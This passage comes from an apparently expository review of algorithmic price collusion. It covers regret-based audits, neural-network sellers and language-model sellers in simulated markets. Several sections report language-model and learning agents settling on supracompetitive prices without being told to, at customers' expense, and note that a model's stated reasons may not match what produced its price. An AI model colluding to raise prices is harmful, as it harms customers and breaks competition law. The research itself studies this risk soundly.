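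A no-regret algorithm guarantees that its average external regret shrinks to zero as T grows, whatever its rivals do. Exponential weights, for example, adds up what each price would have earned so far and chooses prices with higher totals with much higher probability. Hartline (2026) shows in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that no deterministic algorithm can offer this guarantee, because an opponent that can predict its choices can make every choice wrong. The UCB rule's guarantee holds only when demand is steady. When two UCB sellers settle on 2 in the two-price market, each has an average regret of about 0.25.

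### The proof for two prices

The difference between a seller's actual profit in the two-price market and what it would have earned by always charging 0.5 comes only from the periods in which it charged 2. Each of these periods adds 0.25 to the difference if the rival also charged 2, and 0.625 if the rival charged 0.5.

Each period in which a seller charges 2 therefore adds at least 0.25 to its total regret. If it charges 2 in a share f of all periods, its external regret, averaged over all periods, is at least 0.25f. A seller with an average regret of 0.01 thus charges 2 in at most 4% of periods. This share shrinks to zero as regret does, so two no-regret sellers must both charge 0.5 almost all the time.

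The proof makes no assumption about how the sellers explore, what they remember or whether they use the same algorithm. With k prices and a maximum profit of h, Hartline's bound on the expected regret of exponential weights after T periods is 2h√(ln k / T). In this market, the bound falls to 0.01 after about 43,000 periods.

Low regret rules out high prices sustained by punishment as well as those caused by mistakes. Two patient sellers who follow the Pavlov rule and always charge 2 are playing best replies in the repeated game. Each still has a regret of 0.25, because the formula assumes that the rival would have kept charging 2 after a price cut. Another measure, policy regret, accounts for the rival's response. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, regard algorithms that minimise policy regret as a problem for competition, because such algorithms can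 settle on prices that are not best replies in the one-shot game.

### Why external regret is too weak with many prices

The proof relies on 0.5 being a dominant strategy. Longer price lists usually contain no dominant price, and in that case a seller can have no external regret even when prices are high.

Suppose two sellers with no costs compete for one customer per period, who will pay up to 4 and buys from the cheaper seller. Prices are in whole cents, starting at 0.01. The monopoly price is 4 and the competitive price is at most 0.02. Both sellers charge the same price each period, repeating the cycle 1, 1, 2, 4. The average price is 2, and each seller earns an average of 1 per period.

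| Fixed price | Periods in which it would win the customer | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 3.99 | One in four | 0.9975 |
| 1.99 | Two in four | 0.995 |
| 0.99 | All | 0.99 |

Neither seller has external regret, because no fixed price would have earned more than 1. A high fixed price would rarely have made the sale, and a low one would have earned too little per sale. But a seller that had charged one cent less than it did in every period would have earned 1.99, so its swap regret is 0.99.

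*Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) shows that, in markets like this one, M sellers without external regret can keep the average price as high as M/e^(M−1) times the monopoly price, which is 74% of the monopoly price for two sellers, 41% for three and 9% for five. With two or more no-regret sellers, the average price cannot exceed this level, even if the market contains other sellers with arbitrary strategies.

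If both sellers have low swap regret, neither regularly charges more than 0.02. A seller charging the highest price that either regularly charges can at best tie with its rival. If that price were above 0.02, some lower price would have earned the seller more in those same periods, so its swap regret would not be low. More generally, if every seller's swap regret vanishes, the frequencies of their price combinations approach a correlated equilibrium of the one-shot game, in which each price is a best reply to the rival prices that tend to accompany it. A seller can achieve low swap regret by running a separate no-regret learner for each price on its list and combining their recommendations.

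High prices are possible without external regret, but ordinary no-regret algorithms don't necessarily reach them. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that two mean-based learners end up at competitive prices when the cheaper seller serves everyone. A mean-based learner, such as exponential weights, rarely charges a price that would have done clearly worse than another against its rival's past prices. Both learners first abandon the highest price, which makes the next highest a poor choice, and so on down. With 20 prices, the proof covers only games of more than 10^100 periods, which makes its timescale useless in practice, but the Exp3 sellers in the bandit simulations came close to the competitive price far sooner.

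This result depends on both sellers being mean-based. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, construct a market with differentiated products in which one seller manipulates a mean-based rival. Both sellers charge supracompetitive prices for a fixed share of the game and earn more than in any correlated equilibrium, yet neither has external regret in the long run.

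### High prices without threats

Low swap regret restores competition only if every seller has it. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues find that when one seller uses a no-regret algorithm and the other optimises against it, prices can stay high even though neither seller threatens the other.

In the market with a customer who pays up to 4, let seller A use any no-regret algorithm. Seller B ignores A's prices and draws its own at random each period, charging 1 with probability 49%, 2 with probability 25% and 4 with probability 26%. A's best options are:

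| A's price | A wins if B charges | A's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 3.99 | 4 | 1.04 |
| 1.99 | 2 or 4 | 1.01 |
| 0.99 | Anything | 0.99 |

A learns to charge 3.99, which is its best reply to B's prices. B then makes the sale whenever it draws a price of 1 or 2 and earns 0.99 on average. The customer pays 2.03 on average, about half the monopoly price.

If B charged 3.98 instead, it would win every customer until A learned to undercut it, and B would then lose the high price it profits from. Given the prices A actually charges, B's external regret is 3.98 − 0.99 = 2.99 per period. B accepts this regret because it is optimising against A's algorithm rather than A's current price.

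B can earn more with a finer price list. If the monopoly price is scaled to 1 and B charges at least q with probability c/q, for every q between c and 1, then A earns about c at any price in that range. B can make A prefer a price just below 1 by shifting these probabilities slightly. B then earns c × ln(1/c), which is highest when c = 1/e, or about 0.37. At that value of c, each seller earns 1/e and the average price is 2/e, or 74% of the monopoly price. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found nearly the same figure numerically for lists of up to 200 prices.

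Their theorem proves a weaker guarantee under a weaker assumption about B. If B earns at least as much as it would by choosing prices uniformly at random, both sellers' profits stay above some fixed fraction of the monopoly price, however fine the price list. The fraction in the proof is only about 1% for B and far smaller for A. For a fine list, a direct calculation gives a better bound on the average price. A's best reply to uniform random prices is 0.5, which leaves B with a profit of 1/8. The average price equals the two sellers' combined profit, so it is at least 12.5% of the monopoly price whenever B earns at least 1/8.

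If seller A's algorithm has no swap regret and seller B draws its prices from its best fixed probability distribution, the most either can gain per period by switching to any other algorithm approaches zero over time. This pairing can produce high prices even though neither seller makes threats or fails to optimise.

The result assumes that there are two sellers with no costs, and that customers buy a fixed total quantity at any price up to the monopoly price. It also assumes that A observes the probabilities with which B chooses its prices, not just the prices, that the game is long, and that A never replaces its algorithm. A version of the theorem holds for logit demand if customers are sensitive enough to price differences.

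B also has to find a suitable pricing rule. A learner that tests single prices and looks only at immediate profit would tend to undercut 3.99. B would discover that random pricing is profitable only if it kept each rule it tested in place long enough for A to adapt. Few of the algorithms in the pricing simulations do this.

Collina and colleagues extend the analysis to larger markets. Suppose N sellers are in a collusive equilibrium and one with no more than the median profit switches to a no-regret algorithm. The highest price that can persist is then on the order of (1 + ln N)/N times the monopoly price, a fraction that shrinks towards zero as N grows. But if the other sellers know who switched and can choose new strategies, the price can stay close to the monopoly level in a market of any size.

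### What low regret implies about exploration

Exponential weights requires the profit that every price would have earned. A seller that sees only its own profit has to explore to learn this. Exp3 adapts exponential weights to this case by dividing each observed profit by the probability of charging the price that earned it. If a seller charges 0.5 with probability 5% and earns 1.25, it records 25 for that price in that period. It records zero for 0.5 in every period when it charges something else. These records average to the correct 1.25, but they are very noisy, especially for prices that are rarely charged. The version Hartline describes therefore gives every price a minimum probability.

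Exploration causes regret. With ε = 0.1 in the two-price market, a seller charges 2 in at least 5% of periods, so its regret never falls below 0.0125. Regret therefore can't vanish under a constant ε, even if the seller has learned to favour the competitive price. Hartline's version sets ε = (k ln k / T)^(1/3), which for two prices is 11% over 1,000 periods and 1.1% over a million. The best regret bound Hartline cites for Exp3 falls to 0.01 after about 150,000 periods, over three times as long as when the seller knows what every price would have earned.

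These bounds limit the total profit a seller loses by experimenting, but not how it experiments. A no-regret seller can experiment at random times, in blocks or on a fixed schedule, and its experiments may coincide with a rival's. In a game of a million periods, joint experiments in the first thousand would add less than 0.001 to average regret. The guarantee requires only that the seller later correct any false conclusions it drew from those experiments.

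The same exploration rule can lead to different levels of regret. ε-greedy sellers whose ε fades over time may end up pricing at 0.5 with almost no regret, or stay at 2 with a regret of 0.25. Competitive pricing also doesn't require a regret guarantee. The synchronous Q-learners of Asker and colleagues are deterministic and have no such guarantee, yet they priced competitively.

### Auditing sellers by their regret

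Hartline and colleagues propose that regulators test sellers for low swap regret (they call it calibrated regret). In each period, the seller's software records the probability it gave each price, the price it drew and the resulting sales. The regulator divides each period's sales by the probability of the price drawn, as Exp3 does with profits, to estimate how much the seller would have sold at other prices. The regulator doesn't need the source code or the rivals' prices. Because it may not know the seller's unit cost, it calculates regret for every plausible cost and uses the lowest result.

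The audit allows sellers' prices to move together, as when all hotels charge more on busy days. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) supports allowing this, arguing that learning algorithms inevitably exchange information through the market and that banning all such exchange would be a mistake.

Hartline and colleagues use an example to show why the audit should test swap regret. Seller 1 can recognise customers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, while seller 2 always charges 0.66. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Seller 1 has no external regret, because any single price would lose the benefit of telling customers apart. But it has swap regret, because it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66.

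The audit needs a great deal of data. To pass, a seller's estimated regret plus a margin of error must be no more than twice the target regret. If the seller gives each of its k prices a probability of at least m, and the highest price is 1, the margin at 95% confidence is at most

k × (1/m + 1) × √(2 ln(40k²) / T)

With ten prices, a target of 0.05 and a seller that gives its rarest price a 1% probability in every period, the margin alone exceeds the limit of 0.1 until the seller has logged about 1.7 billion periods. At one price a minute, that takes more than 3,000 years. Exploring more would shrink the margin but raise the seller's regret. Hartline and colleagues (2025) acknowledge the problem and recommend the method for online markets with very frequent transactions.

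That paper also drops the requirement that sellers try every price in every period. For a price the seller had no chance of charging, the refined audit assumes that sales would have been as high as at the nearest lower price it might have charged, or the maximum possible if there was no such price. A seller that never tests price cuts therefore doesn't benefit from the missing data, whereas it could if the regulator looked only at observed profits.

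Unknown costs are a more serious weakness. Hartline and colleagues simulated two memoryless Q-learners with costs of 0.1 and 0.2. The sellers mostly settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail the test if the regulator knew its cost but pass if the regulator considered 0.3 plausible. The researchers suggest investigating what costs are reasonable in the market, or requiring pricing software to log the cost that the seller enters.

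A seller that isn't colluding can also fail the audit because it prices badly. Hartline and colleagues consider this acceptable, since suitable algorithms are widely available and a firm has little reason to use one that doesn't optimise. Auditing only some sellers would be a more serious weakness. In the example of high prices without threats, seller A could pass while the customer paid about half the monopoly price, and only an audit of seller B would reveal the regret that keeps prices high.

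## Neural-network learners and language models as sellers

Nearly all the algorithms discussed so far store a separate number for each price. Some newer sellers store what they have learned in a neural network instead, and others use a language model to set prices. If exploration, updating and memory affect prices as the earlier results suggest, we should be able to predict how these sellers will price before looking at the simulations.

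### Three kinds of neural-network seller

A deep Q-network (DQN) explores ε-greedily, as a tabular Q-learner does, but each update to its neural network shifts the estimates for many prices. It also stores past observations and learns from a random sample of them every period, a technique called experience replay.

In the two-price example, a tabular Q-learner needed 21 more successful price cuts before its estimated value for 0.5 exceeded that for 2. A DQN stores past observations and replays them, so it can learn from one cut many times. It should therefore miss fewer profitable cuts and charge less than a tabular Q-learner. Replay should also make punishment harder to learn, because many stored observations date from when the rival priced at random.

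Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) has no exploration rate ε. It explores by drawing each price at random from its current probabilities, and it learns only from its latest batch of periods. If both sellers charge 2 with probability 90%, charging 2 earns 0.90 on average and charging 0.5 earns 1.19, so a typical batch raises the probability of charging 0.5. But if that probability has already shrunk to 0.1%, about 95% of 50-period batches contain no price cut. PPO sellers should therefore price competitively unless their probability of charging low prices shrinks too soon.

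Frick studies soft actor-critic, in which a network called the actor determines a preferred price and how widely to vary prices around it. The algorithm adds a bonus for randomness to the seller's profit and adjusts the bonus to keep average randomness close to a target.

Exploration of this kind never fades out, but it stays close to the preferred price. If the target applies to the actor's output before the software converts it into a price, the standard deviation around the preferred price is about 0.02 in the standard logit market, or a twentieth of the distance between the competitive and the monopoly price.

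A seller that keeps testing nearby prices should drift down to the competitive price unless its rival punishes price cuts. Frick's sellers could learn to punish cuts because they observe last period's prices and maximise average profit, which gives later periods the same weight as the current one.

### Three algorithms in three markets

Deng and colleagues paired identical sellers in the standard logit market and in an all-or-nothing market with no costs and demand of 1 minus the lower price. They also ran the all-or-nothing market with each seller's supply capped at 0.6 units. Every seller chose from 15 prices. The table shows approximate profit gains over the last 10,000 periods, based on 20 runs each.

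| Algorithm | Logit | All-or-nothing | All-or-nothing with limited capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular Q-learning | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| DQN | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| PPO | 0 | 0 | 0.34 |

Q-learning has the highest gain in all three markets, as predicted. Part of the neural-network sellers' smaller gain comes from having to choose prices from a list. In the logit market, rounding to the nearest available price can produce a gain of 0.12, so DQN's gain of 0.1 is not evidence of collusion.

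The all-or-nothing markets have even coarser price lists, which run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.071. If both sellers charge 0.071, neither can earn more by changing its price alone, and their profit gain is already 0.27. With limited capacity, the same is true when both charge 0.143, and their profit gain is then 0.49. DQN and PPO may therefore have been fully competitive in all three markets. The Q-learners were not competitive in the two all-or-nothing markets, where their prices clustered near the monopoly price.

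The neural-network sellers probably didn't rely on punishment either. Their results hardly changed when they could see only their own past prices and so couldn't directly detect a rival's price cut. Q-learners that remembered only their own last one or two prices ended close to the competitive level.

#### Neural networks against a trained Q-learner

In another experiment, Deng and colleagues trained pairs of Q-learners for a million periods, turned off their learning, and let a DQN or PPO seller learn against one of them. In the logit market, the Q-learner's price stayed at about 1.8 and the new seller's price settled at about 1.6. The new seller's profit gain was mostly above 1, while the Q-learner's was around 0.

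The most profitable reply to a rival that always charges 1.8 is about 1.61, so the neural-network sellers had learned almost exactly the best response. They permanently undercut the Q-learner, which did not retaliate enough to stop them. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* calculated that a rival could profit by undercutting trained Q-learners in this way, and here ordinary learning algorithms learned to do it. The result doesn't show that neural networks would beat a Q-learner that was still learning, because it is much easier to learn against a rival with a fixed rule.

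#### Do mixed pairs compete more?

Deng and colleagues' detailed results don't support their conclusion that pairing DQN with PPO makes supracompetitive prices even less likely. The researchers ran two parallel markets, with PPO learning in one and DQN learning in the other. In each, the other seller used a copy of its network that the researchers refreshed every 1,000 periods.

Where PPO was learning, it priced close to the competitive level in the logit market, but DQN's price rose towards the monopoly level. In the all-or-nothing market, PPO's price settled at around 0.4 and DQN charged more. Customers in that market buy from the cheaper seller, so they paid about 0.4, below the monopoly price of 0.5. When both sellers in that market used PPO, their profit gain was about 0.

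The experiment's design may explain this result. A DQN copy in the market where PPO learns can't react to the sales it loses there, because its updates come from the other market. The bandit simulations are better evidence that mixing algorithms lowers prices, because both sellers learned in the same market.

#### Does the comparison isolate exploration?

The researchers gave all three algorithms the same price list and both neural-network algorithms the same network size. But switching from Q-learning to DQN replaces the table with a network, adds experience replay and shortens training from 1,000,000 periods to 100,000. Switching to PPO also changes how the seller explores. The researchers argue that Q-learning locks in high prices because it updates immediately after each observation, that replay breaks this pattern in DQN, and that PPO benefits from small, steady updates. They did not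 vary any of these properties separately.

According to *Algorithmic collusion: A critical review* (2021), Han found in an earlier experiment that adding replay to Q-learning made collusion somewhat less common, but that DQN did not collude with or without it. Replay therefore can't be the only thing that kept DQN's prices low. The clearest remaining explanation is the network itself, which uses each observation to update its estimates for many prices.

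In 2021 work cited by Sivachandran and Paleja, Hettich found that deep Q-networks (DQNs) reached collusive outcomes faster than tabular learners. *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) reports that both PPO and DQN sellers can charge supracompetitive prices without being instructed to. Later results from Deng and colleagues show that these algorithms don't inevitably lead to such prices, but don't establish that they reliably price competitively.

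### Neural networks that learned to charge more

Frick used the same logit market, and sellers in both studies could see both firms' recent prices. The last row of the table gives the price that would produce each average profit gain if both sellers charged it.

| | DQN | PPO | Soft actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Deng and colleagues | Deng and colleagues | Frick |
| Available prices | 15 | 15 | Any price in the range |
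| Periods of training | 100,000 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| Average profit gain | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Equivalent common price | 1.50 | 1.47 | 1.56 |

The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions. Frick's sellers priced only about 0.06 above the DQN sellers, in a market where the monopoly price is 0.45 above the competitive one. Their average gain was lower than the 0.4 that Frick calculates for sellers who price at random, although about one run in ten ended with a gain above 0.5. Prices first fell towards the competitive level and then rose again, so the sellers had not simply kept their initial prices.

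#### How much was punishment?

Of the one-period price cuts that Frick forced on trained sellers, 36% were unprofitable. In those cases, the rival typically cut its own price for one period, and both sellers then raised their prices gradually. When Frick repeated the cut for five periods, 83% of the previously unprofitable cuts remained unprofitable. This is evidence that some sellers learned to punish price cuts.

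The 36% figure is hard to interpret because the share of unprofitable cuts can be high either because sellers have learned to punish cuts or because prices are low. At the competitive price, no cut is profitable, even if nobody punishes it. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive, 41% of cuts were unprofitable, and the share fell to 29% before recovering.

Frick also reports that the profitable cuts typically gained only hundredths of a percent or less. An unpunished cut would gain about as little, so these small gains don't show that punishment was nearly perfect. If both sellers charge 1.56, the best cut raises a seller's profit by about 0.9% for one period, or about 0.009% averaged over the 100 periods of the test. Undercutting at this price gains so little that a seller has almost no signal to learn from.

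This may explain why continued exploration didn't bring every run down to the competitive price. The sellers kept testing prices, but mostly through small changes, worth a fraction of a percent, against a rival whose price was also varying. Three sellers had an average gain of about 0.25, and 30% of the forced cuts were unprofitable.

#### Why PPO's results conflict

Frick reports in a footnote that PPO reached a profit gain above 0.8 in about 5,000 periods. It did so by charging high prices whatever its rival did, not by punishing price cuts. Deng and colleagues found a profit gain of about 0 for PPO in the same market.

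Memory can't explain the difference, since a seller that charges a high price regardless of what it remembers isn't using its memory. Training length might explain it, because Frick's figure comes from one twentieth of the training time that Deng and colleagues allowed, and PPO may reach a high price early and lose it later. The probabilities in Frick's version may also have concentrated around a high price before the seller had tested enough price cuts. Running both versions for 100,000 periods and recording how widely each still varied its prices would help decide between these explanations.

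Longer simulations support the competitive result, at least in all-or-nothing markets. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) paired seven learning algorithms in every combination for ten million periods. PPO ended at competitive prices against itself and four of the other six algorithms. The exceptions were a UCB bandit and an algorithm that always charges the best reply to its rival's recent prices. Against the best-reply algorithm, the market price ended 46% of the way from cost to the monopoly price.

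A patient learner may profit from getting such a rival to raise its price, much as a seller can profit from charging high prices against a no-regret algorithm. PPO's long-run price therefore depends on its opponent as well as on how it explores.

Neither training length nor the market explains the higher prices under soft actor-critic. Frick's sellers trained for half as long as the DQN sellers, and longer runs showed the same pattern. The remaining differences are the algorithm, its exploration, its continuous prices and possibly its objective, although Deng and colleagues' pseudocode for DQN also maximises average profit. No experiment has changed these one at a time, so Frick's result supports the claim that cleverer algorithms can collude faster, but doesn't establish why.

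### Language models bring knowledge of markets with them

Each time a language-model seller has to set a price, the pricing software sends the model a text with instructions, some market history and often notes the model wrote earlier. The model replies with a price from the first round on, instead of starting from random prices or arbitrary Q-values. Its network doesn't change during the game, so everything it learns about this market has to be in the text.

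A language model's training data already contain a great deal about price wars, undercutting and cartels. The model has no exploration rate ε and no schedule for reducing it. Its prices vary because its replies are partly random, because it may be instructed to experiment, or because it tries something new on its own.

The earlier results suggest two predictions. Sellers that use the same model and see the same prices should often change their prices together, as identical UCB bandits do, so prices should be lower when sellers use different models. And if high prices depend on sellers reacting to a rival, hiding the rival's price should lower prices.

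#### The same model can price high or competitively

Bichler and colleagues tested the second prediction by giving one model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, two different ways of setting prices:

- **Full history.** Every period, the model reads the record of the last 100 periods, including its rival's prices, and names one price.
- **Summary.** Every 25 or 50 periods, the model reads a table of its own average sales and profit at each price. It assigns a probability to each of 21 prices, and the software draws prices from these probabilities until the next update.

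In an all-or-nothing market with a cost of 0.10, customers were willing to pay up to 0.36. With two full-history sellers, customers kept 15% of the total gains from trade, at an average price of about 0.32. With two summary sellers, they kept 95%, at an average price of about 0.11. Prices up to 0.126 are competitive on this price list.

The instructions to explore can't explain the difference, because the full-history sellers and the summary sellers that updated every 50 periods had the same model, randomness setting and advice. Both were told to explore many strategies while avoiding actions that would undermine profitability.

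The researchers started with full-history sellers in the logit market, where prices were near the monopoly level, and changed one feature at a time to find out what did matter. Replacing the single price with a set of probabilities made no difference. Either hiding the rival's price or replacing the full history with a summary roughly halved the gap between the actual and competitive prices. With all the features of the summary version in place, the price was only 13% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. Each version had only five runs, and results varied widely between runs, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

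These results support the prediction about hiding prices, but hiding them doesn't always make a market competitive. The researchers also paired a full-history seller with a summary seller that updated every period, in the all-or-nothing market. The market price over the last 100 periods averaged about 0.36 in a run where the summary seller could see its rival's price, and 0.26 in a run where it couldn't, which is still well above the competitive level. The full-history seller kept returning to a high price, and the less informed summary seller learned from its own sales that prices below that price were profitable, and earned 71% of the profit.

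Prior knowledge can also replace a long period of trial and error. Another run paired a full-history seller with a rule that raised its price one step after a sale and lowered it one step after a period without one. From period 3, the model matched the rule's price. The two split the sales, so the rule kept raising its price, and by period 21 both were charging the highest price customers would pay. At that point, a Q-learner would still have been setting prices almost entirely at random.

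### Four models in one market

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested the prediction about mixing. Four sellers competed for 200 periods in a logit market where the competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. Each used the cheapest model from one of four providers: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano or DeepSeek's Flash model.

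Each seller was instructed to maximise long-run profit, and the instructions did not include any mention of undercutting or coordination. The sellers saw everyone's prices for the last 20 periods but not the demand function. Lee ran 20 games for each of 11 line-ups: four with a single model, six with two sellers from each of two models, and one with all four models.

The table shows averages over the last 50 periods. A run counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of those periods. The last column compares each mixed line-up with the average of the single-model markets for the models in it.

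| Line-up | Average price | Profit gain | Settled runs out of 20 | Effect of mixing on profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 | – |
| Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 | – |
| DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 | – |
| GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 | – |
| Gemini and Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 | +0.16 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 14 | +0.25 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 16 | −0.19 |
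| Gemini and GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 1 | +0.06 |
| Claude and GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 3 | −0.36 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 | 2 | −0.15 |
| All four | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 | −0.38 |

The GPT market shows why both prices and profits need checking. Its average price is the highest in the table, so high that many customers stopped buying, and its profit gain is negative. In 14 of the 20 runs, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2.

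#### Mixing didn't reliably lower prices

The mixed markets had an average profit gain of 0.31, compared with 0.40 for the single-model markets, but the difference was not statistically significant. Markets with all four models were clearly less profitable than the single-model average, while adding Gemini to a market with Claude or DeepSeek seemed to raise profits. No individual line-up's effect remained significant in Lee's main test after correcting for the number of comparisons, and the effect for Gemini and GPT changed sign between the first and second batches of runs.

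Lee traces the pattern to each model's opening price and when it stops adjusting. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Both then cut their prices for about 30 periods, after which Gemini changed its price in only 8% of periods and Claude in 3%. Because Gemini starts highest and stops early, markets that include it tend to settle at higher prices. GPT keeps making small adjustments towards its rivals' prices, which keeps the other models adjusting theirs too.

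Punishment seems too weak to explain the high prices. Gemini and Claude responded to a new undercut by cutting their own prices about half the time in the first 30 periods, but only about one time in five after that. When two Gemini sellers faced two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. The DeepSeek sellers had a profit gain of 0.87 and the Gemini sellers 0.59, and this gap persisted because Gemini rarely responded.

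Mixing a language model with a different kind of algorithm had a clearer effect. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that two patient sellers using the same language model reached sustained collusion after 195 rounds on average. When one of them faced a Q-learner instead, sustained collusion didn't emerge in runs of 1,000 rounds. The language model tried to establish a high price, but the Q-learner didn't follow. A Q-learner usually needs far more than 1,000 rounds to learn anything about its rival, so the failure may be due to its slow learning rather than the mixture itself.

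### Is exploration still a useful description?

Predictions based on exploration were most accurate for DQN, which priced below tabular Q-learning in all three of Deng and colleagues' markets. They were less accurate for soft actor-critic, because some sellers that kept exploring still charged high prices that their rivals didn't defend. PPO's results conflict, and explaining them requires knowing how quickly each version narrowed its range of prices.

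For language models, mixing did not lower prices on average, contrary to the prediction. The prediction that hiding a rival's price would lower prices was more accurate in markets with two sellers, where prices fell but often stayed above the competitive level. No single exploration setting determined the price in either study. The information available to the model affected the price in one study, while the other found effects from each model's opening price and the point at which it stopped adjusting.

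An exploration rate is therefore not a very useful description of these sellers. For the summary version, it is more useful to describe how the search moves. Bichler and colleagues built a simple imitation of it that keeps most of its previous price probabilities, favours recently profitable prices and rarely tries prices above its current range. The imitation ended closer to the model's final prices than any alternative they tested. It doesn't explain the full-history sellers, whose notes mostly discussed how the rival would react. Those notes are only indirect evidence, since a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its price.

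Even so, a language model can fail to explore, with the same result as when a much simpler algorithm fails to. In 4 of the 20 all-Gemini runs, all four sellers opened at 3.00 and stayed there. Each earned about 0.034 per period, less than half the competitive profit. If one seller had cut its price to 1.79 while the others stayed at 3.00, it would have earned about 0.54, roughly 16 times as much. In their notes, the sellers described the situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had a reason to leave.

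## When firms choose how much their algorithms explore

In most of the experiments so far, researchers gave every seller the same settings. Real firms choose their own, and each may do better by choosing differently from its rival. In the contest between Q-learning and Exp3, for example, firms free to choose would have abandoned Q-learning, even though joint profit was highest when both used Q-learning.

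Economists model this choice as a two-stage game. Each firm first chooses its algorithm's settings without knowing its rival's choice. The algorithms then compete for many periods, and the firms collect the profits. In equilibrium, neither firm can earn more by changing only its own settings. A pair of settings may fail this test whether it leads to high prices or competitive ones.

Asker and colleagues give an example of the second kind. In their all-or-nothing market, prices average 8.12 if both firms choose asynchronous updating. If either chooses synchronous updating, the market becomes competitive and prices end at 2.13. Firms have no reason to choose synchronous updating, because a firm never loses by choosing asynchronous updating and gains if its rival does the same. With logit demand, a firm earns strictly more with asynchronous updating, whatever its rival uses.

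### What a seller gains by never exploring

In Conjeaud's model, each firm chooses a constant exploration rate ε between 0 and 1 for a memoryless Q-learner. The firm's payoff is its average profit over an endless game. Early losses therefore don't affect the payoff, but losses from random trials do when ε is positive, because the trials never stop.

Suppose that in the two-price market firm A chooses ε = 0 and firm B chooses ε = 0.1. Firm A still switches prices when its estimate for the current price falls below its estimate for the other. Eventually B charges 0.5 for so many periods in a row that A's estimate for 2 falls below the value of earning 0.625 forever, which is the least that a price of 0.5 can be worth. From then on A always charges 0.5, because it never retests 2. B learns that 0.5 is its best reply but still charges 2 in 5% of periods. This exploration raises A's average profit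 to 0.656 and lowers B's to 0.594, compared with a competitive profit of 0.625.

If both firms choose ε = 0, so that neither ever explores, the outcome depends on the starting Q-values, which Conjeaud draws at random. For some starting values, both firms stay at a high price permanently, and for all others they earn at least the competitive profit in the long run. Their expected long-run profit is therefore higher than the competitive profit.

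A firm can therefore earn more than the competitive profit by not exploring (setting ε to zero), whatever its rival chooses. Neither firm would accept less in equilibrium, so both must earn more than the competitive profit in every equilibrium. In one equilibrium, neither firm explores, because a firm that explored alone would earn less than the competitive profit.

The theorem doesn't establish how much more the firms earn. In the two-price market, the guaranteed profit gain against a rival with ε = 0.1 is only 0.08, and it is smaller if the rival's ε is between 0 and 0.1.

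The result also depends on the starting values. Conjeaud considers sellers whose Q-values start at the average profit against a rival that prices at random, as in Calvano and colleagues' 2020 experiments. With these values, the proof requires that some price above the competitive one earn more than the competitive profit against such a rival. In the two-price market, a price of 2 earns only 0.5 on average against a random rival, so the condition fails. Two sellers with ε = 0 would start at 0.5 and stay there, an equilibrium with competitive profits.

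In Conjeaud's logit market, the lowest price sellers can choose is the competitive price, so a rival's random trials never go below it. If sellers could also choose lower prices, those trials could hurt a seller that never explores, and its guarantee might fail.

### Why firms explore more than is good for them

Conjeaud also simulated the choice of ε in the standard logit market, with 40 possible values per firm and 50 runs of two million periods for each pair of values. There were two equilibria, one in which neither firm explores and another in which both explore more than would maximise their joint profit. When firms adjust ε to each other's choices, they tend to move towards the second.

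The investment game, in which a shared pool grows by a factor g, shows why. While both players favour investing, the one that explores more learns sooner that keeping its money pays better, and it does so while the other is still investing. In simulations with g = 1.7, exploring more than the other player made these profitable periods longer and more frequent.

The other player can protect itself by exploring more too, but this shortens the periods in which both invest. The increase in exploration has a limit, because players that explore too much never start cooperating, which leaves no cooperation to exploit. Letting firms choose their exploration rate ε therefore reduces collusion but does not eliminate it.

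Competition over ε reduces cooperation more when there are more players. With g = 1.8, average payoffs fell as Conjeaud added players, even when everyone kept ε at 0.079, the average equilibrium value with two players. Payoffs fell much further when the players could choose a new ε. In a larger group, each player's exploration has less effect on overall cooperation, so each has less reason to limit it.

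### When profits earned during learning count

*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* reaches a more competitive outcome by giving the firms a different objective. Each firm chooses a learning rate, a discount factor and a constant exploration rate ε of at most 0.5 to maximize its average profit over all 40,000 periods, including those when it is still learning. Each firm remembers its rival's last price and sets a whole-number price from 0 to 6. The firms have no costs, and the one with the lower price serves the whole market.

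With ten possible values for each of three settings, a firm has 1,000 options. The researchers simulated all one million pairs 40 times each and found a single equilibrium, in which both firms choose α = 0.12, δ = 0.22 and ε = 0.278. In this equilibrium, prices are noisy and average profits are only slightly above the competitive level.

Posted prices may look less competitive than the prices customers pay. If both sellers favoured the competitive price of 1 and explored at this rate, posted prices would average about 1.56, but customers would pay about 1.01 because they always buy from the cheaper seller.

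The paper also concludes that fading exploration, where a firm explores at first and then stops, is not a best response. The simulations didn't test this, because firms could only choose an ε that stayed constant over time. They show only that firms do better with an intermediate ε than with values at either end of the range.

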